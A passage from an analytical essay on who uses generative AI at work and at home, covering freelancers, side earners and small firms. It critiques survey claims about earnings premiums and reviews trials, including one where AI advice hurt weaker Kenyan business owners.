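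One way to test this is to look at personal use, for which the tasks in someone's job matter much less. If education were the whole story, the gap between graduates and others should be about as large at home as at work. Brookings' *How are Americans using AI?* has both figures for 1,163 US adults in June 2025, and INE has them for Spain in the same year:

| Group | Personal use | Use for work |
|---|---|---|
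| US, high school diploma | 46% | 12% |
| US, some college or associate's degree | 60% | 20% |
| US, bachelor's degree or higher | 67% | 33% |
| Spain, upper secondary | 30.1% | 11.5% |
| Spain, first university degree | 39.9% | 30.5% |
| Spain, master's degree or similar | 45.0% | 39.3% |
| Spain, manual workers | 21.0% | 7.7% |
| Spain, non-manual workers | 40.4% | 33.7% |

American graduates were about 1.5 times as likely as people with a high school diploma to use AI in their personal lives, but 2.8 times as likely to use it for work. In Spain, people with a master's degree were 1.5 times as likely as those with upper secondary education to use it personally, but 3.4 times as likely to use it for work.

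Differences in employment explain part of that contrast, because the education rows include people without jobs, who can't use AI at work, and graduates are more likely to be employed. But they can't explain all of it. Even if every Spaniard with a master's degree had a job and only 60% of those with upper secondary education did, employed people with a master's would still be about twice as likely to use AI for work as employed people with upper secondary education.

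The occupation rows avoid the problem because everyone in them has a job. Among Spanish manual workers who used AI, only about a third used it for work, compared with two-thirds of non-manual users. Many manual workers evidently know how to use a chatbot but have little reason to use one on the job. Differences between occupations can also be much larger than those between education groups. INE found that 73% of workers in information and communication technology used AI for work, compared with 24.3% of other workers. (The English version of the table appears to have the two labels swapped, since it lists 20.6 million technology workers among 21.3 million employed people.) The Federal Reserve's survey also found a wide range between occupations.

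Workers' tasks don't fully explain whether they use AI. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports on the July poll, in which respondents identified which of ten common tasks they did and then whether they used AI for them. Among people who did each task, 57% used AI for designing computer systems or software, 46% for analyzing data, 39% for reading work documents and 25% for maintaining records. Even in software design, where AI could plainly help, 43% didn't use it. Some of the difference between people who did the same task may come from how broadly the tasks were defined, since "analyzing data" can mean adding up sales or evaluating a clinical trial. Employers' rules may account for more.

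The Census Bureau's figures on how often workers use AI also fit the task explanation, though only loosely. Among workers who had ever used AI on the job, 75% of those with a bachelor's degree had used it in the past week, compared with 59% of those with a high school diploma or less. This difference is much smaller than the nearly threefold gap in using AI to summarize information. Non-graduates who have found a use for AI seem to return to it almost as often as graduates do. But the pattern may also arise because only the most enthusiastic non-graduates had tried it.

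In 2025, 67.1% of Spanish non-users of generative AI said they had no need for it, and 43.4% said they didn't know how to use it, according to INE. People could give several reasons. The task explanation predicts a lack of need, but education could also play a part, since some non-users didn't know how to use the tools.

A worker's job seems to matter more than their degree for whether they use AI, but personal use still rises with education. A cleaner test would compare graduates and non-graduates who do the same tasks, and ideally measure how well they do them.

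People with higher incomes are also more likely to use AI for work. In the Brookings survey, 9% of people with incomes under $30,000 a year used AI professionally, compared with 34% of those with $100,000 or more. In Spain, the share of people using AI for work was between 12% and 15% in every group with a household income below €3,100 a month, and rose to 27.8% at €4,400 and above. Neither result shows whether AI raised anyone's income.

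### Gaps within the same occupation

The main earlier study of people who do similar work is Humlum and Vestergaard's *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (2025). They surveyed about 18,000 people in Denmark around the end of 2023, each working in one of 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, including software development, journalism and teaching. They linked the answers to official records of each person's pay and work history, which isn't possible with ordinary polls.

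About half of these workers had used ChatGPT. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work, and a gap remained between men and women who shared a workplace and did similar tasks. Younger and less experienced workers used it more. Among workers with similar experience, users already earned slightly more than non-users before ChatGPT appeared, so a simple comparison of their incomes after 2022 would partly reflect this earlier difference.

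Many non-users in Denmark saw the tool's potential but named employer restrictions or a need for training as obstacles. Independent workers have no employer to restrict their use, though a client may forbid AI, and they still face the need for training.

Newer data on the gap between men and women are mixed. In Spain, the gap in any use of generative AI shrank from 4.0 percentage points in 2025 to 1.1 in 2026, and the gap in use for work was 0.9 points. In the United States, Brookings found in June 2025 that 25% of men and 17% of women used AI professionally. In the Census Bureau's March 2026 survey, men were still more likely than women to use AI for some tasks, such as searching for information (42% versus 31%). Among workers who had ever used AI on the job, 30% of men and 17% of women had used it every day in the past week. Women may be catching up with men faster in trying AI tools than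 in using them daily.

The newer figures compare all men with all women, so they don't establish that the Danish gap has closed. Women are more likely than men to work in offices and schools and less likely to work on building sites, which should raise their AI use relative to men's and could hide a gap between, say, male and female accountants. The age gap looks small in the United States, where 34% of workers aged 18 to 49 used AI to write communications or instructions, compared with 29% of those aged 50 and over. This comparison isn't within occupations either.

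### Who pays for the tools

Many employees use AI at work without a subscription from their employer. In its March poll with Epoch, Ipsos (2026) asked 373 employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks how they got access to it. A third used a service that their employer paid for or provided, half used their own subscription or none, and 11% used both an employer's service and their own. The rest were unsure or skipped the question. So half of these workers were in much the same position as freelancers in how they got AI software.

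Only 4% of US adults paid for ChatGPT themselves, and 5% paid for Microsoft Copilot. Employers and schools provided Copilot to 10% of adults and ChatGPT to 3%. Epoch suggests that this difference reflects Copilot's inclusion in Microsoft 365, which many offices already buy. Workers can therefore have an AI subscription through their employer even if nobody decided that their job needed one.

People with paid access used AI more for work. Epoch found that 38% of employed AI users on free plans used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own plan and 76% of those with a subscription from their employer. Employers provide subscriptions for work, which partly explains the 76% share, so that figure doesn't by itself show that freelancers lose out by not having one. Epoch also notes that cause and effect could run either way, since heavy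 users may reach the limits of a free plan and then pay for a better one or ask their employer to.

In practice, someone with no employer chooses between a free plan and a personal subscription. Free plans can stop working when the user needs them. In the March poll, 34% of all AI users, including those who paid, said that at least once or twice a month they had to wait before sending more messages, and 18% noticed a switch to a slower or less capable version at least that often. A copywriter with a deadline that afternoon may have to pay because, unlike a hobbyist, they can't wait until the next day.

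People with side income may have a third option if their main job comes with an AI subscription. An accountant could use an employer's AI tool for private bookkeeping clients, though the employer may forbid it and the clients may not want their records entered into it.

Epoch's July poll improved the question about payment by separating personal subscriptions from free use, which the March poll had combined in one answer. For each service, workers could now choose a free plan, a personal subscription, an employer's subscription, or both kinds of subscription. Epoch then compared five broad occupational groups: computing, engineering and science; management, business and arts; sales and office work; services; and trades, production and transport.

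Each group has between 49 and 207 respondents, which is too few for precise comparisons. If half of a group of 49 had an employer's subscription, the 90% confidence interval would run from about 39% to 61%, and unequal weighting would widen it. Epoch advises using the results only to look for large differences. The groups are also a poor match for independent work. The management, business and arts group combines freelance photographers with nurses, lawyers, teachers and marketing managers, most of whom have an employer who could buy the tool. If 60% of that group had paid access through work, the figure for freelance photographers could still be close to zero.

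Employers also encourage and sometimes pressure workers to use AI. In organizations that had adopted AI, Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported its use were 1.7 times as likely as others to use it at least a few times a week. The support may not be the cause, since managers may support AI most where it is already useful. In the Groundwork survey, 51% of people who used AI at work at least a few times a month did so mostly or only by choice, and 14% mostly or only because their employer required it. Most regular use would therefore probably continue without a boss, which is consistent with the small gap between employees and the self-employed in Spain.

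### The smallest businesses

Surveys of businesses are another possible source on independent workers, since many of them run a business of one. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of US businesses had used AI in the previous two weeks. The share was below 20% among firms with up to four employees and 37% among those with at least 250. Use grew over the period in firms with 20 or more employees but didn't change significantly in smaller ones. Poleg's *AI adoption by firm size*, which uses the same survey, reports that about a fifth of the smallest firms used AI by August.

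These rates are far below the 53% to 62% of workers in the household surveys, partly because the unit of measurement is different. A one-person business uses AI only if that person does, while a large firm could answer "yes" because of any one of hundreds of people. If each worker had an independent 20% chance of using AI, 20% of one-person firms would have a user, but so would 89% of ten-person firms (1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup> = 0.89). Only 37% of the largest firms report any AI use, so respondents evidently don't count every employee who uses a chatbot. Differences by firm size are therefore weak evidence about whether individuals in small businesses use AI less. Brookings asked individuals and found almost no difference, with 29% in small businesses and 27% in larger ones using generative AI professionally.

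Wording matters even more in business surveys than in household ones. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then changed the phrase to "in any of its business functions", so that marketing or bookkeeping would count. Allen calculates that reported use rose by 10.6 points in professional services, to about 33%, and by 7.5 points in manufacturing, where it more than doubled. Most of these increases must come from the new wording, because actual use is unlikely to have risen so much between two rounds of a survey that runs every two weeks.

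The new wording also changed how small firms rank. Under the old question, firms with one to four employees had the second-highest rate of any size group in February 2025, at 7% compared with 11% for the largest, according to ITIF's *AI Can Improve US Small Business Productivity* (2025). Under the new question, use rises steadily with firm size. A likely reason is that the owner of a tiny design studio uses AI on the designs, which the old question already covered, while a large manufacturer uses it in human resources or customer service, which only the new question covers. Much of the increase from 7% to the later 20% reflects the change in wording rather than growth in use.

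Weighting produces another large difference. Allen cites a Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta survey of executives in which 78% of the labor force worked at firms that used AI in November 2025, while the Census Bureau found that 18% of firms used it. Allen attributes the difference mainly to the mix of firms and the unit of analysis. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that weighting the bureau's results by employment raised the figure only from 18% to 32%. The remaining gap is 46 points, so the questions and the people who answer them probably matter more than Allen suggests.

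The Census survey's main drawback for studying independent work is that it samples only businesses with employees. This excludes sole traders with no payroll and therefore most one-person businesses, including the typical freelancer and nearly everyone with side income. A consultant who has incorporated and draws a salary from the company can still appear in the smallest size group.

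## What freelancers and side earners report

Surveys of freelancers and side earners reach people whom business surveys leave out, such as an illustrator with no payroll or a nurse who sells candles online. Most of these surveys come from companies that sell services to such workers or to their clients. The results may be right, but the companies often publish a striking percentage with little information about who answered. Academic interview studies explain their methods far better, but each has only a few dozen participants, so they can show how AI changes someone's work but not how many people it affects.

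### Do independent workers use AI more than employees?

Ruul reports that 74% of US independent workers used generative AI in 2025, compared with 69% of employees. It doesn't name a source, but both numbers appear in MBO Partners' *Why Independent Professionals Are Leading the Way in AI Adoption* (2025). MBO Partners (2025) describes itself in its press material as part of Beeline, which sells technology for managing external workers. Both businesses benefit if companies believe freelancers are ahead on AI.

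The most detailed account of the 74% is MBO Partners' *Independents Rewrite the Playbook Using Generative AI*. Use among independent workers was about a third in 2023 and 65% in 2024. MBO Partners calls the 74% regular users, yet only one in four independent workers used AI frequently. The text gives no sample size and no adoption rate for employees. (The only 69% in it is the share of independent workers who felt hopeful or excited about AI.)

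A gap of 5 points is small for a survey like this. If MBO Partners had asked 1,000 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be about 4 points. A difference in age between the groups could also produce the gap on its own. Among independent workers, 87% of those under 30 used AI, compared with 57% of those over 60, so moving a sixth of a sample from the oldest group to the youngest would raise its overall rate of use by 5 points.

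The 69% for employees is also far above the 45% that Gallup found in the same year. MBO Partners probably defined use more loosely or surveyed too many technology enthusiasts, and either would inflate the figure for independent workers too. Spain's official statistics are better evidence, and they show employees and the solo self-employed using AI for work at nearly the same rate.

Differences among independent workers may be larger. In January 2026, the web hosting company Hostinger surveyed 1,014 owners of side businesses in the United States and 1,456 in India through Cint, a supplier of survey respondents.

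| Age of side business | Use AI, United States | Use AI, India |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 63% | 87% |
| 3–12 months | 66% | 92% |
| 1–3 years | 67% | 93% |
| Over 3 years | 46% | 92% |

Hostinger warns that established American businesses could fall behind newcomers who use AI. It argues that the type of business can't explain the gap in AI use between newer and older American businesses, because Indians run similar side businesses and show no gap. But the two countries could have the same overall mix of businesses even if the older American ones were mostly in lawn care and the newer ones in online sales. AI use in India is also so high that it leaves little room for a gap.

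Owners' reasons for not using AI fit the idea that older businesses have less use for it. According to Dynamic Business, 52% of non-users who had run their business for more than three years said their business didn't benefit from AI, compared with 28% to 31% of non-users who had started in the past year. They could be wrong, but someone with a full list of regular customers needs less help with advertising than someone looking for a first sale.

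### Who pays for a subscription

Freelancers can use AI heavily without paying for it. In a 2026 survey of Japanese freelancers by the company Growthfree, 78.3% used generative AI for work at least once a week and 45.6% almost daily, but 74.4% used only free plans. The source for these figures, AI News' *Over 70% Do Not Pay for Generative AI* (2026), is an automated summary that gives neither the sample size nor the recruitment method. It also doesn't specify whether the 74.4% refers to all the freelancers surveyed or only to those who use AI, but in either case no more than about a quarter paid.

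Freelancers on free plans may have little reason to upgrade. Nearly half of Growthfree's respondents thought AI cut their working time by 30% or more. Their most common complaints were uneven quality (58.3%) and worry about false information (54.0%). A better model might reduce both problems, but a user who has tried only the free version can't easily tell how much better the paid one is.

Some technical workers are spending much more on generative AI. PR Times' *IT Engineer GenAI Spending Surges* (2026) covers a survey of 435 IT engineers by Freelance Board, a Japanese service run by INSTANTROOM. The number who spent over 15,000 yen a month on generative AI rose 2.7-fold in a year, and the coding tool Claude Code was the most popular. The ratio doesn't show how common such spending is, since a rise from 2% to 5.4% would also be 2.7-fold. Programmers may have more to gain from an expensive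 tool than workers such as interpreters.

If paid tools are much better than free ones, spending could widen the gap between freelancers who can afford them and those who can't. Cost doesn't seem to be the main reason people avoid AI altogether. Among the established non-users in Hostinger's survey, 1% cited cost and 6% cited a lack of training. But these people could have used AI for free, so the survey offers little evidence about users who would like a better plan.

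### Do freelancers who use AI earn 34% more?

Upwork, which earns its money from contracts between clients and freelancers on its platform, publishes the most detailed of the company reports. *Future Workforce Index* (Brett and Liu, 2026) combines the platform's own records with a March and April 2026 survey of 2,400 skilled US knowledge workers, both employees and freelancers. The survey covered only people above the administrative level who earned more than a set minimum, which excludes many beginners and people with small side incomes.

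In its summary of the results, Upwork (2026) states that freelancers "performing AI work" on its platform earn 34% more per hour than those "not incorporating AI". The trade article *Skilled Freelancing Jumps 36% as AI Rewards Expertise Over Routine Work* (Allwork.Space, 2026) turned this into a claim that freelancers using AI earned 34% more per hour than those who did not.

Upwork's description of its method suggests that the 34% is the difference in pay between two kinds of job. The figure evidently comes from platform records, in which a language model identified "AI-related jobs" and sorted them by how they involved AI. A copywriter who drafts everything with ChatGPT would probably fall into the comparison group if neither the client nor the contract mentioned AI, while a programmer who builds a customer-service chatbot and writes all the code by hand would count as doing AI work. Upwork's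 phrase "not incorporating AI" makes the figure easy to misread.

Even with a perfect record of who used AI, the figure would not measure AI's effect. Suppose two trades have 100 freelancers each, and AI changes nobody's pay. One trade pays $60 an hour, and 80% of its freelancers use AI. The other pays $30, and 40% use it. AI users would still average $50 an hour, compared with $37.50 for non-users, because more of them work in the better-paid trade.

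| | In the $60 trade | In the $30 trade | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI users | 80 | 40 | $50.00 |
| Non-users | 20 | 60 | $37.50 |

Users earn an average of (80 × $60 + 40 × $30) ÷ 120 = $50, and non-users earn an average of (20 × $60 + 60 × $30) ÷ 80 = $37.50. Users earn 33% more even though AI has not raised their earnings. The whole difference is a selection effect, because two-thirds of users work in the better-paid trade, compared with only a quarter of non-users. Differences in AI use between real occupations are often larger than in this example.

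A premium can appear even when AI lowers its users' pay. If AI cut every user's pay by 10%, to $54 in one trade and $27 in the other, users would average $45, still 20% more than non-users.

The mix of jobs can skew the comparison in the same way. If clients ask for AI work more often in programming than in data entry, AI jobs will pay more on average because programming pays more. Comparing people within each trade would remove this problem and reduce the invented premium to zero. To account for skill and ambition too, researchers would need each person's pay from before they started using AI, which Humlum and Vestergaard had for Denmark.

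The 40% premium that Ruul reports has the same weakness. *AI Freelance Skills Demand 2026*, an article for self-employed people, attributes what appears to be the same figure to a global survey of over 4,360 freelancers. The sample is large, but sample size does not reduce the selection effect shown in the invented example. The article also reports that some freelancers now finish in about 2.5 hours work that used to take six, and charge the same for it, so their profit per hour has "nearly tripled". Going from six hours to 2.5 is a 2.4-fold gain, and it lasts only while clients keep paying the old price.

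Upwork's figures on change over time are more informative than the premium. The number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production grew by 90% in a year while earnings per contract fell by 13%, so total earnings in the category would have risen by about 65% (1.9 × 0.87 = 1.65). In what Upwork calls AI-augmented professional services, where experts in an established field add AI to their work, volume grew by 72% and earnings by 22%. If the 22% is also per contract, total earnings more than doubled.

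Upwork concludes that AI rewards judgment and that simpler AI work may pay less as it spreads. The numbers fit that account, but earnings per contract could also have fallen because the jobs got smaller. A client who used to order ten illustrations may now order three at the same price each. The average would also fall if clients began to mention AI in advertisements for ordinary design work, because low-paid design jobs would then count as AI work, even if the pay for each job stayed the same. The totals also don't show what individual freelancers earned, since the number of people sharing the work may have grown even faster.

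In the survey half of the report, the share of skilled knowledge workers who freelance rose from 28% to 38% in a little over a year. According to Recruiting Headlines' *Freelance Nation*, Upwork surveyed 3,000 people for the previous edition between December 2024 and February 2025. With samples of that size, chance could explain only two or three of the ten points. Such a rapid shift in how Americans work would be remarkable, so much of the rise seems more likely to come from a difference in how Upwork recruited the two samples.

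### Do side earners who use AI make twice as much?

The claims about side income are bolder. *AI Is Giving Side Hustlers a Serious Income Boost* (Hill, 2026) covers a survey in which side earners who used AI reported twice the monthly income and said they saved nearly nine hours a week. Doubling an income is a much larger effect than most experiments with AI would suggest, even if people spent all the saved time on paid work.

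An older survey found almost the same ratio and published enough detail to check it. *Side Hustle Stress*, a June 2023 survey by Self Financial, which sells credit-building accounts, covered 1,018 Americans with and without side income. Side earners who used AI made an average of $876 a month, compared with $394 for those who didn't.

Self Financial's own figures suggest that very low earners account for only about a quarter of the gap, although it names them as the main cause. Among non-users, 32.3% made less than $50 a month, compared with 8.9% of users. If the people in that bracket earned about $25 each, the remaining users averaged about $960 and the remaining non-users about $570, so most of the gap would remain even if both groups had the same share of very low earners.

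Self Financial also suggests, more convincingly, that AI users may work in technology, which typically pays better than work such as courier jobs. This is the selection effect from the two-trade example. Hours could matter too, because someone who spends 20 hours a week on a side business has more reason to learn a new tool than someone who spends two, and will usually earn more with or without it.

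Hostinger's 2026 survey also can't establish whether AI use raises income or higher income leads to AI use. Dynamic Business reports that AI use rose with side income at every level Hostinger measured. Among people who made $1,000 or more a month, 60% of those with businesses over three years old used AI, compared with 70% to 84% of those with newer ones. Owners of successful businesses may adopt AI because they have more invoices and messages to deal with. To separate the two explanations, a survey would have to follow the same owners from before they started using AI.

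The reported saving of nine hours a week is hard to believe for most side earners. In Self Financial's survey, about 61% spent ten hours or less a week on their side work, and the Federal Reserve found that 70% of people with gig activities spent under five. Someone who now works five hours a week would have needed 14 without AI. MBO Partners also reports an average saving of nine hours, but for independent workers in general, many of whom work full time. About a third of workers who had used AI in the past week told the U.S. Census Bureau that it cut one to two hours from their tasks. People are probably poor at estimating how long a task would have taken without a tool they use every day.

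Even basic figures on side income vary by survey sponsor. In QuickBooks' *Land of the free, home of the hustle*, a December 2025 survey of 3,000 US adults, 47% said they had earned money from a side hustle that year. Ruul puts the share at 27% and average earnings at $104 an hour. At that rate, six hours a week would bring in about $2,700 a month, but only about 8% of Self Financial's respondents made more than $2,000 a month. Their average was $688 a month, and nearly half made $250 or less. A few high earners can raise an average far above what most people make, so if a survey reports only an average for AI users, that figure may reflect the earnings of only a few of them.

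A survey by Florida Tech, a university that offers online degrees, found that 39% of Generation Z workers used AI to earn money outside their main job. That share is high, but it covers only an age group that uses AI more than others do, and it doesn't show whether these workers would have earned the same money without AI.

### Learning without an employer

Interviews help explain why a freelancer might use AI heavily and still feel no better off. For *Upskilling with Generative AI*, Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them for about an hour each. They recruited everyone through a job posting on Upwork and accepted only people who had freelanced on a platform for at least a year and had already used generative AI to learn skills. The study therefore can't estimate how many freelancers use AI, and it leaves out anyone who quickly gave up freelancing.

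Nearly half of these freelancers spent two to five hours a week learning new skills, and another 24% spent more than six. If paid work is available, someone who charges $30 an hour loses $120 a week in earnings by studying for four hours, far more than a typical AI subscription costs.

Clients largely decide what freelancers learn. One interviewee had to learn three project-management programs because three clients each used a different one. Another learned web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites, because many clients asked for it. AI adds uncertainty, since a skill may lose its value before the freelancer earns anything from it. Imteyaz and colleagues describe a shift from learning for growth to learning for survival, in which people choose skills that will help them win work soon over skills that might help their career in five years.

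AI also makes learning easier. Freelancers asked chatbots to break large subjects into small steps that fit between jobs. They could ask basic questions without revealing their weaknesses to clients or rivals. Other freelancers gave more relevant advice, but they were also competitors and often reluctant to share what they knew. Only 44% of respondents rated peer learning groups highly, compared with 54% for AI-guided learning and about 70% for self-paced online courses.

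These ratings are rough. To take part, people had to have used generative AI for learning, yet only 70.4% ticked "AI learning tools" when asked how they learned. Some may have thought the phrase meant dedicated educational software rather than ChatGPT. When asked what they used AI for, only 12% chose expanding their skills, while 47% chose creative support such as brainstorming.

In open-ended answers about AI's effects, the freelancers made 124 positive comments and 110 negative ones. The most common positive themes were learning (30) and efficiency (29). The most common theme overall was more competition (33), including from beginners who could now do work that once took expertise. Other concerns were relying too much on AI or losing skills (25) and the cost of better tools (11).

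Imteyaz and colleagues also identify "invisible competencies", skills that freelancers learn with AI but can't easily prove to clients. A self-taught data analyst may learn to build a forecasting model but have no certificate, past project or colleague to confirm it. About 31% of respondents had turned to professional certification, often more to prove a skill than to learn it. If proof is the obstacle, AI could make teaching cheaper without helping newcomers much. Freelancers with long client histories would find it easier to sell a new skill because clients already trust them. The study has no data on earnings or hiring, so it can't show whether this happens.

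### Does checking AI's work erode skill?

Rajpal (2026) argues in *From Producing to Validating* that AI can also make freelancers less skilled. Clients generate a first draft themselves, find that it has errors or sounds artificial, and hire a freelancer to correct it for less than they once paid for original work. A writer who spends the day correcting AI drafts gets less practice at writing. Since freelancers learn mostly through paid jobs, they may have no other way to maintain their skills.

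Rajpal describes this as a two-stage trap. At first, freelancers stay busy correcting AI output. As AI systems improve, they need less correction, and eventually they can do the checking as well. Freelancers who have spent years on corrections are then left with weakened original skills and no new ones to sell.

Translation is the main precedent. Machine translation created the job of post-editing, which means repairing a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. Clients pay less for this work, although finding a fluent mistranslation can take more care than writing a fresh translation. Rajpal sees the same change in programming, where developers increasingly review AI-written code. Staff engineers have colleagues who review their work and employers who may pay for training, while freelance programmers often have neither.

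*From Producing to Validating* is a workshop position paper, not a finished study of deskilling. It draws on published research and on interviews from an ongoing project. Rajpal worked on both this paper and *Upskilling with Generative AI*, and neither tested freelancers' skills before and after they started using AI. Some respondents to the survey by Imteyaz and colleagues worried about losing skills, but that is weaker evidence than a decline in what they can do without AI.

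The argument about pay is also in tension with Autor and Thompson's model. If finding AI's mistakes takes expertise, few people can do it well, and the model predicts that they should earn more. Rajpal answers that clients treat correction as simple work that almost anyone can do. That view could last a long time where clients can't judge quality, as with a translation into a language they don't read. It seems less likely to last in software, because a program that crashes gives the client a good reason to pay for someone better next time.

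*Using the Tool That Replaces You* (Hasan, 2026), which draws on interviews with freelancers in Bangladesh, quotes a web developer who said that clients often build 60 to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck. Finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. These clients use AI for the easy part of the job and leave work that beginners can't do. Senior developers might keep a good hourly rate, though for fewer hours per project, and juniors would lose the tasks they used to learn from.

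### The adoption bind

Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers in Bangla between May and August 2025, recruiting them through personal networks, referrals and Facebook groups. Each had completed at least three paid projects and earned more than $300. Most were young, and 25 were students. Hasan had worked as a platform freelancer for three years. A language model made a first pass at sorting the 96 answers about AI into themes, and Hasan then checked each one against the transcript.

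Of the 30 people, 21 used generative AI in their work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. AI users were more likely than the others to say this (13 of 21, compared with 3 of 9), but with so few people the difference could easily be due to chance. Use was most common in design and media, where 10 of 11 people used AI.

Eleven of the 16 thought that replacement mainly affected others, such as beginners, people who did basic tasks, or freelancers in another field. One marketer said that AI would replace people who "cannot do anything", while those who were fairly good could use it to become more productive. A web developer saw the damage in graphic design and writing but found that web work was still in demand. Only five of the 30 described replacement and included themselves among those at risk.

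This may help reconcile Hasan's interviews with MBO Partners' survey, in which only 5% of US independent workers strongly believed that AI put their work at risk within three years. MBO Partners asked about people's own jobs, while Hasan asked about freelancing more broadly. Many people seem to expect AI to harm their trade but not them, and some of them must be wrong.

Hasan's term for the result is "adoption bind." Each freelancer adopts AI to avoid falling behind, but competitors and clients have the same tools, so the work comes to look easy and its price falls. The translators described by the earlier formula faced a similar problem.

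The interviews add some detail about how prices fall. One freelancer said their community used to have an unwritten rule that nobody would design a logo for less than $5, but people were now doing it for $1 to $3. Another participant described clients who offered less for a design and explained, "I can do this with AI, too." Clients could get a lower price by making a believable threat, without trying AI themselves, so a freelancer's income can fall before anyone's output rises. In terms of the formula, *p* can be negative even when *q* is zero. AI exposure scores would miss the effect of clients' beliefs about what AI can do.

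Lower prices may have had causes other than AI. The participant who described the cheaper logos first blamed inexperienced newcomers who undercut everyone, then design websites (such as Canva) and AI. AI may have helped some of those newcomers enter the market, or they may have come anyway. Only three participants spoke directly about pressure on prices, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their earnings. Hasan presents the bind as a proposition to test and suggests tracking the price of the same kind of task over time, along with the share of jobs that go to new accounts.

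A fall in pay for simple tasks would matter a great deal to people like Hasan's participants, 18 of whom supported their families at least in part. It could also make becoming an experienced freelancer harder, because a student who can no longer sell basic logos has to find another way to get the reviews and practice that better-paid work requires.

### Informal workers in poorer countries

There is almost no evidence on how informal workers in poorer countries use AI or whether they gain from it. Hasan's study is among the most relevant, but it covers people who sell digital work online, mostly to clients abroad. A student in Dhaka who uses ChatGPT Plus to build websites has little in common with a street trader in the same city, even if neither has a contract or social protection.

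Hostinger's figure of around 90% AI use among side-business owners in India may be accurate for people who answer online surveys, but it can't be generalized to all side earners there because many vendors, tailors and home-based workers never see such surveys. For example, if only a tenth of a country's side earners could be reached online, and 90% of that group used AI compared with 5% of the rest, an online survey would show 90% use when the true rate was 13.5%.

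Low exposure scores in poorer countries suggest that AI can do few of the tasks in most informal jobs. That is a reasonable guess for bricklaying, but the scores could miss other uses, such as a market trader's use of a chatbot to read an official letter or translate a supplier's message. To find out, interviewers would have to visit households, because the existing surveys are most likely to miss people who never go online. They would also need to ask about AI inside messaging apps, because some people may use it without knowing that it is AI.

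## Who improves most in experiments with AI

Side earners who use AI may earn more because of the tool, or because they were already ahead. Randomized trials can separate these explanations, and since 2023 researchers have run enough of them to compare workers of different skill levels. The earliest results suggested that AI helps weaker workers most, and later trials have found the same for some kinds of work. But in the trial closest to independent work, AI advice hurt the weaker half of a group of Kenyan business owners.

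### The early levelling results

In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks from their own occupations and rewarded good work. A randomly chosen half could use ChatGPT. The participants included marketers, grant writers, consultants and data analysts, according to MIT News. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, raised the quality of the writing by 18% and narrowed the gap between workers, according to the journal abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang on the productivity effects of LLMs* (2023). Two weeks later, people who had used ChatGPT in the experiment were twice as likely as the others to report using it in their real job.

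*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers as they gained access to an AI assistant. With the assistant, the workers resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality, while the most experienced and skilled became slightly faster but their quality fell slightly. The 2023 version of the paper put the gain for novices and low-skilled workers at 34%. For example, if a novice who resolved two issues an hour improved by 34% and a veteran stayed at three, the veteran's lead would fall from 50% to about 12%.

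The workers got the assistant at different times, and the researchers compared how the workers' output changed, much as in a difference-in-differences study. Because access was not randomized, the estimate would be too high if managers had given the assistant first to teams that were already improving. The advantage of the design is that the workers were helping real customers instead of doing an invented task.

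*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) reports in its literature review that several later studies found the same pattern. Among 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group, AI improved the work of the weaker half by about 43% and that of the stronger half by 17%. In three field experiments with 4,867 software developers, an AI coding assistant increased completed tasks by 26% on average, and by more among less experienced developers.

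AI can narrow the gap in scores without making weaker workers more skilled. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn of "passive pasting", in which workers hand in the AI's text unchanged. If two copywriters both submit ChatGPT's press release, their scores will be nearly equal even though the weaker one hasn't become a better writer.

### AI advice for Kenyan business owners

Besides carrying out tasks, freelancers decide what to sell, how much to charge and where to look for clients. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues tested whether AI helps with decisions like these. They ran a randomized trial with 640 small business owners in Kenya, mostly in food, clothing and farming.

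The researchers recruited the owners through Facebook advertisements in 2023 and surveyed them three times before the trial began. They then gave 322 randomly chosen owners free access, through WhatsApp, to an adviser that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. It answered business questions with three to five suggestions, and owners could enter a number to learn more about any of them. The researchers advised these owners to describe their situation in detail and warned them that some of the advice might be wrong. The other 318 owners got links to business training guides. Otis and colleagues explain in a 2024 version of the paper that such guides made a good placebo because people rarely use them. The researchers surveyed all the owners about their revenue and profit four more times over about two months.

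The owners were young (26 on average) and well educated (53% had completed college). The researchers split them by revenue and profit before the trial, so "low performers" means the owners of the weaker half of the businesses, not people with little schooling.

On average, the AI adviser made no detectable difference. After the rollout, monthly profit averaged 25,987 shillings among owners with the adviser and 25,699 in the control group. But the weaker half of owners with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than similar owners in the control group, while the stronger half may have done over 15% better. If a strong owner earned three times as much as a weak one without AI, changes of that size would raise the ratio to about 3.8.

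The loss is better established than the gain. After correcting for the number of effects they tested, Otis and colleagues report a p-value of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if AI made no difference. The p-value for the difference between the two halves is also 0.02.

Most experiments with AI measure only performance, so a trial that measured revenue and profit is especially useful, even though the owners reported the figures. Like other trials, it can't show what would happen if everyone had the tool. For example, a discount that wins customers from the shop next door stops working once that shop offers it too.

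### Why the weaker owners did worse

The chat records don't support the explanation that the weaker owners asked worse questions. These owners sent an average of 18.7 messages, compared with 15.5 from the stronger owners, and the median owner in each half received 15 pieces of advice. For the 2024 version, Otis and colleagues also trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions which half the owner belonged to. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance.

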